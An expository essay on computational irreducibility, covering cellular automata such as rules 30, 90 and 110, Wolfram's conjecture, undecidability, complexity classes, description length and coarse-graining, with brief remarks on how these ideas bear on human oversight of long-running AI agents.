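# Human understanding and oversight of computations that cannot be shortcut

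## Processes that seem to have no shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, meaning a method that gives its outcome with substantially less work than carrying out its steps. Many processes studied in science do have shortcuts. An astronomer can use a formula to find the position of a single planet circling a star on a given date, without following the planet day by day. Nobody has found a comparable formula for three bodies that attract one another, so astronomers usually compute their motion in small steps up to that date. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s and proposed that processes without shortcuts are the more common kind. Philosophers have since asked what it means to understand such a process, complexity theorists have asked which processes can be proved to have no shortcut, and people who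 build or regulate AI systems have asked whether they can oversee systems whose behavior they cannot predict.

### Cellular automata and the shortcut in rule 90

The standard examples come from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its current value and those of its neighbours. An elementary cellular automaton has a single row of cells, each either 0 (white) or 1 (black), and a cell's new value depends only on the cell itself and the cells immediately to its left and right. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 elementary rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight new values as a binary number.

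| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre cell, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A person can update a row by hand under rule 30. Suppose the row has three adjacent black cells, 111, and every other cell is white. The white cell just left of the block and its two neighbors form the pattern 001, so that cell turns black. The first black cell has the pattern 011 and stays black. The middle cell has 111 and turns white, and the last black cell has 110 and also turns white. The white cell just right of the block has 100 and turns black. Every other cell has 000 and stays white, so the new row is 11001. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. MathWorld's *Rule 30* lists the same sequence.

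Rule 90 has a shorter description: the new value of a cell is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Write a(x, t) for the value of cell x after t steps and ⊕ for exclusive-or. One step is then

a(x, t+1) = a(x−1, t) ⊕ a(x+1, t).

Applying the rule to each term on the right gives the value two steps on:

a(x, t+2) = a(x−2, t) ⊕ a(x, t) ⊕ a(x, t) ⊕ a(x+2, t) = a(x−2, t) ⊕ a(x+2, t).

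The middle cell cancels because any value combined with itself by exclusive-or gives 0. So two steps of rule 90 equal one step of the same rule with the neighbours two places away. Doing this two-step jump twice cancels the middle cell again and gives a four-step jump with the neighbours four places away. The same argument can be repeated indefinitely, so after 2^k steps, each cell is the exclusive-or of the starting values of the cells 2^k places to its left and right.

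This is a shortcut in the full sense, and it works for any starting row. Since 1,000,000 is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), seven jumps replace a million updates of the row. Each jump doubles the number of earlier cells that matter, so the value of a single cell after a million steps is the exclusive-or of 2^7 = 128 cells in the starting row. Computing that value one step at a time takes about half a trillion cell updates.

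### Rule 30 and the trouble with appearances

Nobody knows a jump of this kind for rule 30, although its formula looks close to those of rules that do have one. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, the new value under rule 30 is p + q + r + qr, keeping only the remainder after division by 2. Without the product qr, the formula becomes rule 150, which has an easy jump. If rule 150 starts from a single black cell on row 1, the cell beside the centre on row n is black exactly when n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. A million ends in six zeros in binary, so that cell is white on row 1,000,000. The calculation takes about as many operations as n has binary digits. In rule 30, the product prevents the cancellation that made rule 90 easy. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram reported that the expressions for successive steps grow more complicated, with no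 sign of simplifying in a way that would save work.

In that 2019 announcement, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column, the cells directly below the single black cell from which the pattern starts. One question is whether computing the nth cell of the column takes an effort at least proportional to n. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram's evidence against a much faster method consists of failed attempts to find patterns in the column or compute it faster. The column does not become periodic in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 white. He found no significant deviation from randomness in many statistical tests, and he tried without success to train a neural network to compute the column faster. He is clear that this evidence is not a proof. He even expects that known regularities of the full pattern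 could reduce the number of updates somewhat below n², which would leave the question about n open. MathWorld's entry, which cites material as recent as August 2026, describes the prizes and mentions no solution.

Parts of the rule 30 pattern do have shortcuts, such as the diagonals parallel to its right-hand edge. Each cell's value on one of these diagonals depends only on the previous cell of the same diagonal and on the two diagonals nearer the edge. The outermost diagonal is all black and the next one alternates. If two neighbouring diagonals together repeat every P rows, the next one in must repeat every P or every 2P rows. One can therefore find a cell close to the edge on a very distant row by dividing the row number by the diagonal's period and looking up the remainder. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, computed the rightmost 121 nonwhite diagonals up to row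 2^40, about a trillion rows down, and proved that nested structure appears there. This method has not so far given a shortcut for the centre column, because the periods can keep doubling further in and the centre cell is further from the edge on every row.

The apparent noise in a picture of rule 30 does not show that the computation has no shortcut. Rule 90 started from a random row also produces a disorderly picture, with triangles of all sizes scattered over it, and the seven jumps work on it as before. Wolfram himself gave a more striking example in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a cellular automaton with ten colours whose successive rows are the decimal digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A cellular automaton can double a decimal number because each new digit depends only on the old digit and on whether the digit to its right is 5 or more. The result looks complex, but one can reach row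 n without n doublings. Squaring repeatedly, and multiplying by 2 wherever the binary form of n has a 1, gives any cell in about n(log n)³ operations, against n² for running the automaton.

Shortcuts are also sometimes discovered late. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that computing the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier digits. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them, although according to Wolfram it still takes effort at least proportional to n. A long search that fails to find a shortcut is some evidence that none exists, but mathematicians had the same evidence about the digits of π before Plouffe's discovery.

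### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram's conjecture goes far beyond rule 30. He writes in *A New Kind of Science* that he spent a huge amount of time looking for a direct way to compute the cells of patterns like this one, and that his lack of progress first led him to consider irreducibility. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) began from the observation that anyone predicting a physical system must use a computer, which is itself a physical system. A shortcut exists when the predictor's computations are more sophisticated than those the system can perform. But some physical systems can act as universal computers, machines that can carry out any computation given the right starting state. No predictor can perform more sophisticated computations than these systems, so he concluded that for them "no shortcut is possible."

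That argument covers only systems that can act as universal computers, which Wolfram recognized as a limitation. People had shown how to build such computers out of electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, and gases of hard spheres with obstructions, but the constructions were arcane, and hard problems would be rare if they occurred only there. Wolfram's thesis was that hard problems are common. He stated it cautiously at this stage, writing that shortcuts "may well be the exception rather than the rule" and that the last four of the seven cellular automaton patterns he illustrated were "probably" irreducible.

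In the 2002 book, Wolfram made the bolder claim that a system always has a shortcut if its behaviour is repetitive or nested, but that "in practically all other cases" it does not. He based this on what he calls the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. He argued that this is the highest level of sophistication, and that nearly everything that looks complicated has reached it, including the brains and computers people use to make predictions. Predicting a system in general requires outrunning it, he reasoned, and a predictor that is only as sophisticated as the system cannot do that. Some cases, like the powers of 2, look complex and still have a shortcut, but he strongly suspected that they are very rare.

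The book's text at Wolfram Science presents the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, so nobody can prove or refute it as they would a theorem. The inference from it is also weaker than it looks, because two machines can be equal in power while running programs that differ enormously in difficulty. A universal computer can run a program that only prints zeros, for example. Wolfram conceded a version of this point in 2019, when he noted that universality is a statement about the existence of suitable starting states. It doesn't establish what happens from one particular start, such as a single black cell, or how long a particular result takes to compute. There is a proof that the elementary rule 110 is universal, but there is no such proof for rule 30.

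Exceptions may also be less rare than estimated, because a process whose shortcut nobody has found looks exactly like a process without one. Counting the known exceptions therefore gives only a lower bound on their number. Wolfram may still be right, and rule 30 has resisted a good deal of effort. But the claim that most complicated-looking systems are irreducible remains a conjecture. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) treats it as one, and adds that the intuitive definition of irreducibility is not robust and needs to be replaced by a formal one.

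### Predicting, explaining, verifying and controlling

If rule 30 is irreducible, what a person loses depends on what they wanted from the process.

People may want to predict such a process, that is, to learn its outcome with less work than running it. Irreducibility rules this out by definition, at least for the outcome in question, but other questions about the process may still take little computation to answer. In rule 30, for instance, every cell outside a central triangle is white, and a very short calculation shows whether a given position is outside it.

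Explaining a cell's colour is a different task from predicting it. Anyone with the table for rule 30 can explain why a certain cell is black by tracing it to the pattern of the three cells above it, then tracing those to the cells above them, and so on back to the single black cell at the start. This account leaves out no cause. Wolfram makes the same distinction when he says that the rules behind complex behaviour may be extremely simple even though deducing their consequences takes an irreducible amount of work. But for a cell on the millionth row, the account can include something like a trillion cells, and philosophers disagree about whether a person who has it understands anything. Conversely, someone can use the rule about zeros at the end of a binary number to predict rule 150 perfectly without any idea why it works.

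Verifying an outcome that somebody else claims to have found can take far less computation than finding it. Suppose the task is to search for a starting row of 100 cells that a given automaton turns into a particular pattern after 100 steps. There are 2^100 possible starting rows, or about 10^30, and for some automata nobody knows a method that avoids searching through a large share of them. But if someone provides a candidate, the checker only has to run the automaton once, which takes about 10,000 cell updates. If the claim is instead that a long run ended in a certain state, the obvious check is to repeat the run, and checking it with less computation requires other methods.

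Controlling a process means keeping its behaviour within chosen limits, steering it, or stopping it, and this may need very little prediction. If rule 30 starts from a single black cell, and someone holds a white cell somewhere to the right at white on every step, regardless of what the rule prescribes, the cells beyond it stay white forever because they have only white neighbours. The person doing this doesn't need to know what the pattern to the left of that cell will look like after a million steps. They need the power to intervene and a reliable fact about the process, in this case that influence passes only between neighbouring cells. Control may depend on prediction where a process has no such fact, or where the only sign of trouble is the final outcome.

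These distinctions matter for AI systems that act over many steps. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token comes from a forward pass, one run of the neural network from input to output, and then becomes part of the input to the next pass. If developers let the model use tools, it can run a program, read the result and choose its next action, which makes the chain longer and adds input from the outside world. The developers have the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, just as anyone can have the table for rule 30. But they may not know any way to find out what the system will do at its ten-thousandth step except to run it that far. An overseer, the person or body responsible for judging the system's conduct and correcting or stopping it, may be unwilling to do that because some actions cannot be undone.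 The resemblance to rule 30 does not prove that any AI system is irreducible, and an overseer seldom needs to know every token in advance. It may be enough to know that the system will stay out of certain files, or that someone can stop it before it sends a payment.

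## What "no shortcut" can mean exactly

A proof that a process has no shortcut must define what counts as work and which outcomes a method must deliver. Three separate theories in computer science are relevant. Computability theory is about whether any method can settle a question. The theory of time complexity measures how many steps a method needs, and the theory of parallel computation measures only the steps that must come one after another. Each theory includes impossibility proofs, and writers on irreducibility sometimes use a proof of one kind of impossibility to claim another.

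### Undecidable questions

The usual model of a method is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that can correctly determine, from the description of any machine and its input, whether the machine will stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If there were such an algorithm, called H, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D. Every candidate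 for H therefore fails on at least one program.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that any property of what a program computes, such as "prints 0 for every input", is undecidable from the program's text if some programs have the property and others lack it. An algorithm that could decide such a property would also solve the halting problem. To see why, suppose that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property (otherwise, use the opposite property), and let G be a program that has it. For any machine M, we can write a new program that runs M and then, if M halts, behaves like G. This program has the property exactly when M halts. Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, or about a limited run, such as what it does in its first thousand steps.

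Both theorems rule out a single algorithm that works for all programs. They do not rule out an answer for a particular program, which matters for arguments that use Rice's theorem to deny that people can control AI. For a single program and input, either an algorithm that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "runs forever" is right, although people may not know which. For example, Zwirn (2023) points out in *Explaining Emergence* that no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, whether it will eventually die out. But anyone can see that a glider, a small pattern that moves one square diagonally every four steps, will survive on an otherwise empty grid.

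*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses undecidability to show that, for every formal theory that proves only true statements, there is an individual program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it. Suppose instead that the theory could prove this for every program that runs forever. One could then run any program while listing the theory's theorems, and either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument gives no reason to think that a program somebody is studying is one of those the theory cannot settle.

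Irreducibility differs from undecidability. Undecidable questions about a process are usually about whether something will ever happen. Irreducibility concerns whether there is a faster way to get the state after n steps than running the process for n steps, which always works. A process can have such a shortcut even when its eventual outcome is unknown. The Russian technology site iXBT described an example in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system around the language model Gemini and applied it to Turing machines with six states. For 11 machines that had no documented analysis, the system found rules that are quick to compute and each cover many steps at once, and proved them in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. Nobody yet knows whether any of the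 11 machines halts. Their rules resemble the Collatz problem, in which one repeatedly halves even numbers and triples odd numbers and adds 1, and the open question is whether every starting number eventually reaches 1. An undecidable system can even have features that are easy to predict, as *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* found for rule 110.

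### Counting steps

Any definition based on speed has to specify which differences in speed matter. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n letters is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs about n. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that extra tapes never help more than this. If a machine with many tapes takes T steps, some one-tape machine can do the same job in about T². One can also speed up a slow computation by any constant factor, for instance by packing several symbols into one. A method that is only ten times faster is therefore not an interesting shortcut, and complexity theorists look at how the number of steps grows with n.

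That approach needs infinitely many cases, because the fastest program for one fixed outcome just prints it. The millionth cell in the centre column of rule 30 is either 0 or 1, so one of two very short programs gives it immediately. This doesn't help someone who doesn't know the cell's value, but the program still counts under a definition that requires only that a fast program exist. Definitions of irreducibility therefore consider only programs that work for every n. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, conclude that traditional time complexity does not capture Wolfram's idea, since it describes how running time grows with the length of the input, and Wolfram asks about a system that starts from one fixed state. Treating the step number n as the input answers most of this objection. But strictly speaking,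 no theorem about growth rates applies to a single finite run, such as ten thousand steps by one AI agent on one task.

Within these conventions, mathematicians can prove that some problems take a long time. The time hierarchy theorem says that if f(n) is larger than n and g(n) grows faster than log n, there are yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in time f(n)g(n) but that no machine can solve in time f(n). For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n². The proof resembles Turing's. It uses a program that takes another program's text, n symbols long, runs that other program on the same text with a clock that stops it after n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. Apart from some bookkeeping about constant factors, any program that always finishes within n² steps gives a different answer from this one when the input is its own text, so it cannot solve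 the same problem. The factor g(n) allows the extra time needed for the simulation and the clock.

Zwirn and Delahaye derive the corollary that nobody can significantly speed up a universal machine, which can run any program, in general. A good universal machine takes about log n times as long as the machine it imitates. Suppose some machine solves a problem in slightly more than n² log n steps, and no machine solves it in n². The universal machine then solves it in slightly more than n² log² n steps. If someone could speed up the universal machine by much more than a factor of log² n on every program, the faster version would solve the problem in n² steps, which is impossible. This theorem comes close to the unproven thesis that Wolfram argued for in 1985.

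It still leaves room for shortcuts on particular programs. The proof that rule 110 is universal supplies starting rows that have a shortcut. Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) explains that one makes rule 110 act as a Turing machine by encoding the machine and its tape in a central pattern with repeating patterns on either side. The running times in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that rule 110 then takes on the order of t² log t rows to carry out t steps of the Turing machine. Anyone who recognises the encoding can run the Turing machine directly for t steps and get the result of the computation much sooner. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on the limits of parallel computation in machine learning, overlooks such shortcuts when it infers from the universality of rule 110 that computing a cell on a distant row "requires simulating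 each step in sequence, without shortcuts."

The amount of computation allowed for encoding and decoding needs a limit too. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) warns that if the decoder can do unlimited work, even a trivial automaton counts as simulating a universal machine, since the decoder can do all the computing. The same problem arises in defining irreducibility, when we have to specify which computations are just the original process in a different form.

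### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Under the simplest definition, a process is irreducible if the only way to learn its nth state is to go through exactly the same n − 1 earlier states. This is too strict, because a program can always take a slightly different path. For example, it could run rule 30 with black and white exchanged on every row, then exchange them back at the end. It would do as much work as running rule 30 without producing the actual earlier rows, so it shouldn't count as a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition under which such a program counts as following the original path.

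They let f(n) stand for the nth state and consider machines that write out f(1), f(2) and so on in order until they reach f(n). Let T(n) be the time the fastest machine of this kind takes, ignoring constant factors. Some other machine M counts as an approximation of this enumeration if it does two things:

- on the way to its result, M writes down intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order;
- a fixed second program P can turn each rᵢ into the true state f(i) in much less time than T(i)/i, the average time the enumeration spends on one state.

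The function f is irreducible if every machine that computes it is such an approximation, perhaps with a final conversion by P.

With this definition, they can prove that an irreducible process has no faster method. Any machine M that computes f can be modified to pause after each intermediate result, use P to convert that result into f(i), write f(i) down, and continue. The modified machine writes out every state in order, so it cannot beat T(n) by more than a constant factor. The pauses add a negligible amount to the total time, so the same limit applies to M.

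The definition needed repairs. Running rule 30 to row n takes about n² updates, and the definition required P to work in much less than n steps. That isn't enough time to write the row down, since it has 2n + 1 cells. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, noticed that this limit makes P impossible for automata of this kind, and allowed P a time proportional to the average. He also separated strongly irreducible functions, where every n requires the long path, from irreducible ones, where infinitely many n do. Without the weaker category, inserting a 1 after each value of a strongly irreducible function would produce a function that fails the test, because half its values are trivial.

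Zwirn also has to assume that a fastest method exists. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest method, since for every program that solves one of them, another solves it much faster. These problems are artificial, and Zwirn leaves them out.

The definition requires that a computation be slow and that it also produce the earlier results on the way to the nth. A program can compute n! by multiplying the numbers from 1 to n in any order, so it may do all n multiplications without ever producing the earlier factorials. The second requirement makes the definition hard to satisfy, and nobody has proved that a specific natural process satisfies it. Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates included rules 30 and 110, 2ⁿ in decimal, and the nth prime number. The powers of 2 fail because repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ much faster than writing out all the earlier powers. The primes fail because mathematicians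 have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a given number without listing them, and modern versions of that method find the nth prime much faster than a full listing.

In 2023 Zwirn wrote that the irreducibility of rule 110 and Langton's ant "remains to be rigorously demonstrated." Langton's ant is an automaton in which an ant walks over a grid, changes the colour of each square it leaves, and turns left or right depending on the colour it finds. On a white grid it wanders for some 10,000 steps, then builds a straight track by repeating a pattern of 104 steps forever. From then on, one can find its position by dividing the step number by 104 and looking up the remainder, so the ant is reducible from that start. Mathematicians have not proved that it eventually builds such a track from every start with finitely many black squares.

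Some authors avoid these difficulties by defining irreducibility as the lack of a shortcut. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) calls a system irreducible if, for almost all starting states, every method of predicting step t takes time at least proportional to t. Its theorem that such a system has no significant shortcut follows immediately from this definition. But neither the definition nor the theorem gives a reason to believe that a given system is irreducible, so the paper's claim that certain biological systems must be irreducible would need a separate proof.

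### Steps that must come one after another

A computation that requires a lot of work can still finish quickly if many processors share it. Under rule 90, the value of a cell after a million steps is the exclusive-or of 128 starting cells. With 64 processors, we can combine these cells in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in seven rounds. The serial depth of a computation is the number of rounds it needs no matter how many processors are available. Running an elementary cellular automaton directly takes t rounds for t rows, with one processor for each cell, and the question is whether some other method needs far fewer.

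Complexity theorists study this with two classes of problems. P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NC contains the problems in P that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning a number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of that length. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel algorithm can translate every other problem in P into it. If one P-complete problem were in NC, the two classes would be equal. Most researchers believe they differ, but no one has proved it.

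The standard P-complete problem is to find the output of a given logic circuit on a given input. To prove that predicting an automaton is P-complete, one shows how to build any such circuit into the automaton's starting state. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does this for automata in which each cell adopts the majority colour of its neighbourhood.

For rule 110, the proof had to use the rule's simulation of Turing machines. The original construction seemed to need exponentially many steps of rule 110, which would have made the translated problem exponentially larger than the original and therefore useless for the proof. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then showed that polynomially many steps are enough. Predicting rule 110 from a starting row and a number of steps t is therefore P-complete when t is written as t marks, which makes the input at least as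 long as the run. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) concludes that unless P equals NC, nobody can predict rule 110 in polylogarithmic time, even with a polynomial amount of parallel hardware.

Even if P and NC differ, this result is weaker than irreducibility. It rules out cutting the number of rounds from t to a power of log t, but not to √t, which would still be a very useful shortcut. It also doesn't rule out large savings on a single processor. The proof of one theorem in *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs, for any chosen k, a P-complete automaton that takes nᵏ steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine. If a starting row encodes such a machine, running the machine directly again saves most of the steps.

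*Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies models of fluids in which particles hop and collide on a grid. It uses a stricter form of P-completeness to argue that predicting t steps in parallel takes at least about √t time, again assuming that two complexity classes differ.

Small changes to an automaton can determine whether prediction is easy in parallel. In a freezing automaton, each cell can change in only one direction. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) notes that prediction is in the class NL for every one-dimensional freezing automaton, and NL lies inside NC. But the paper also proves that predicting a one-dimensional freezing majority rule is P-complete when the rule is applied in two dimensions. Serial depth also bears on how much reasoning a language model has to write out before it answers.

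### Chaos, randomness and description length

Irreducibility is easy to confuse with several other reasons why a process may be hard to predict, such as chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, long-range prediction of such a system would require infinitely precise knowledge of its starting state. Rule 30 is hard to predict because of the computing time required, since its starting row is a single black cell and is known exactly. Some chaotic systems also have shortcuts. One is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If the starting number is sin²θ, the number after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), which can be calculated without going through the steps in between. But prediction is still limited by how precisely θ is known. Any error in θ doubles at every step,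 so someone who knows θ to 50 binary digits has no useful prediction after about 50 steps.

Statistical randomness does not imply irreducibility either. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each cell of the starting row. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that under rule 30, each cell on every later row is then black with probability exactly 1/2. The paper's proof relies on a false lemma, that the exclusive-or of a fair bit and any other bit is fair even if the two are dependent. (The exclusive-or of a bit with itself is always 0.) But the conclusion is true, and simple counting proves it. Any block of k cells on the new row can come from exactly four blocks of k + 2 cells on the old row, since one can choose the two rightmost old cells freely and then work out the others from right to left. All blocks of k cells on the new row are therefore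 equally likely. The same counting works for rule 90, which has an excellent shortcut. The result also does not cover the pattern that starts from a single black cell.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Fewer than one in 2ᵖ of all n-bit strings have a complexity below n − p, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A typical record of a million coin tosses therefore has no description much shorter than itself. The first million cells of rule 30's centre column look like such a record, but their complexity is tiny, because a short program can generate them from the rule, the starting cell and the number 1,000,000.

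Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility through Kolmogorov complexity and rejected the idea. Their counterexample is an automaton that adds one black cell to each end of a black block at every step. A description of row n has to specify n, so the row's Kolmogorov complexity grows with that of n, but the row is trivial to predict.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures the time a universal machine takes to produce a string from its shortest program. (The exact definition also allows slightly longer programs.) A string of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program just prints it. A string of n zeros is also shallow for its length. A deep string has a short description, but recovering the string from that description takes a long computation. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of a string whose ith bit records whether the ith Turing machine halts. The first n bits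 can be described by giving the number of the first n machines that halt. Someone with that number can run all n machines side by side until that many have stopped and then fill in every bit, but this may take an immense amount of time.

Depth is closer to irreducibility than Kolmogorov complexity is, but it is a property of a single object. Each cell in rule 30's centre column is one bit, and no single bit is deep, because a trivial program can print it. Irreducibility depends on whether one program can quickly find every state in a sequence from its step number.

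Description length and running time can vary independently, as the following examples show.

| | Fast to run | Slow to run |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | Bacteria that double every 20 minutes: one cell becomes 2ⁿ cells after n doublings | Rule 30: a table of eight entries, with no known quick way to find a distant cell in the centre column |
| **Long description** | A large lookup table: millions of unrelated entries, each available in one step | A long-running AI agent: billions of weights, and thousands of forward passes that each depend on earlier ones |

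The entries on the right reflect what people know how to do, since nobody has proved that either process lacks a shortcut. Someone can memorise rule 30 in a minute and still not be able to predict what it will do. The lookup table is too large for anyone to take in, but any single answer can be read from it immediately. A long-running agent is both too large to take in and hard to predict.

### What mathematicians have proved about particular rules

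Zwirn and Delahaye sort the elementary automata, started from one black cell, by how quickly one can find row n. Some rules produce a row that never changes. Others, such as rule 158, produce growing rows with a regular structure. Writing down row n of these directly takes about n steps, while running the rule takes about n². Nobody knows a direct method for the last group, which includes rules 30 and 110. Zwirn and Delahaye ask whether any rule in this group truly lacks a shortcut or whether people have not found the shortcuts yet.

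Answers to Wolfram's three prize questions about the centre column of rule 30 would settle parts of this. Mathematicians have made the most progress on the question of whether the column eventually settles into a repeating cycle. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that at most one column of the pattern can do so. In her argument, as Wolfram presents it, a cell's value, its next value and its right-hand neighbour determine its left-hand neighbour, so two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. If both columns repeated, the whole pattern on that side would repeat too, which the starting row rules out. The argument doesn't work for a single column.

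*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) shows that if the starting row has finitely many black cells, and at least one, no column ever settles permanently on one colour. This excludes the simplest kind of period. If a column stayed white forever, running the rule sideways shows that each choice of cells to its right would allow exactly one arrangement to its left. Unless the row is blank, that arrangement has black cells at every second position without end, so the row cannot be finite. If a column stayed black forever, the column to its left would have to stay white, which is also impossible. (A theorem of Jen's had already excluded the black case.) Condrey also shows that if all the black cells start within w cells of the centre, where w is at least 1, the centre column can keep its starting colour for at most w + 2 rows. In Rule 90, by contrast,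 the centre cell stays white forever if the row starts with one black cell on each side of it. The paper is a single-author preprint with only a partial machine-checked formalisation, and it leaves open every longer period, beginning with period two.

Running a computation for a long time is not enough to show whether it has a shortcut. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps one value for at least a million more.

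The prize question on whether black and white are equally common in the long run has no comparable partial answer, and the remaining question, on the effort needed to find the nth cell, has only a small one. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read the binary digits of n one at a time and then output a colour. Such a machine would be a shortcut because it would take only about log n steps, one for each digit of n. Rule 150 has one for the column beside its centre. If the starting row is counted as row 0, rather than row 1 as before, the machine only needs to check whether n ends in an odd number of ones. The paper uses the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's centre column to show that any such machine for that column would need at least 8,191 states if it reads the lowest digits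 first. The result doesn't rule out machines that large. Even a proof that finding the nth cell takes at least n steps would allow a method that takes n steps instead of n².

Condrey and the paper on diagonal periods still treated the prize questions as open in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), mathematicians using AI solved hundreds of long-standing problems between that September and late November, including the Riemann hypothesis. The prize questions and the conjecture that P differs from NC may therefore no longer be open.

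Even without proofs, researchers can measure how often a search for shortcuts succeeds. Zenil and colleagues ran all 2,985,984 three-state, two-symbol Turing machines of a certain type on the inputs 0 to 20, stopping each run after 1,000 steps. They kept the machines that had some unfinished runs and removed duplicates that do the same computation, which left 1,684. For each of these, they gave the results of the finished runs to a Mathematica function that looks for formulas behind sequences of whole numbers. A prediction counted as correct only if it gave the right output, running time and tape use for every input. After they improved the procedure and ran the machines for longer, it failed on only eight machines, or 0.47%. The longest run among the eight took 894,481,409 steps to halt. In a sample of 30,955 four-state machines, the procedure failed on 69.

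These figures don't estimate how common irreducibility is. Wolfram's claim concerns systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple, and most machines this small behave simply. The four-state sample is more selective still, because the researchers kept only machines whose first outputs matched functions they had already seen in smaller machines. A formula that fits 21 values may also fail on later ones. In one case, the predictor gave 45,925 as the next running time in a sequence, but the true value was 43,739. The eight failures show only that one piece of software found no formula for some very fast-growing numbers.

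How the researchers wrote the outputs also affected the results. One machine produces the binary outputs 1, 10, 101, 1010 and so on, a pattern that is easy to continue. The predictor needed decimal numbers, so it received 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42, for which it found the formula (2ⁿ⁺² − 3 − (−1)ⁿ)/6. For several other machines, the predictor missed the pattern because the conversion to decimal hid it.

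## Which predictions survive without a shortcut

Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility in terms of the exact state of a process after n steps. People who make predictions usually want less detail. A weather forecaster needs to know whether it will rain in a city tomorrow, not where each droplet will land. A forecaster who can answer that question with little computation may not care that the full state has no shortcut.

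The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on the 256 elementary cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They looked for coarse-grainings, which are simpler, less detailed descriptions of a system that use fewer, larger units. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

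### Grouping cells into blocks

The method cuts the row into blocks of N neighbouring cells. A function P, called a projection, turns each block into a single coarse cell, and several different blocks may become the same coarse cell. Given a rule A, the aim is to find a projection P and a second rule B that updates the coarse cells correctly, with one step of B for every N steps of A. For every starting row a, they must satisfy

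P(Aᴺ(a)) = B(P(a)).

On the left, we run A for N steps and then group the cells, while on the right, we group the cells first and then run B for one step. If the two sides agree for every row, they also agree after any number of repetitions, so someone who only wants the coarse cells can group the starting row once and then run only B. Checking every possible set of three adjacent blocks is enough, because nothing outside them can affect the middle block within N steps. The attempt fails if two such sets look the same after grouping but lead to different coarse cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only exact agreement.

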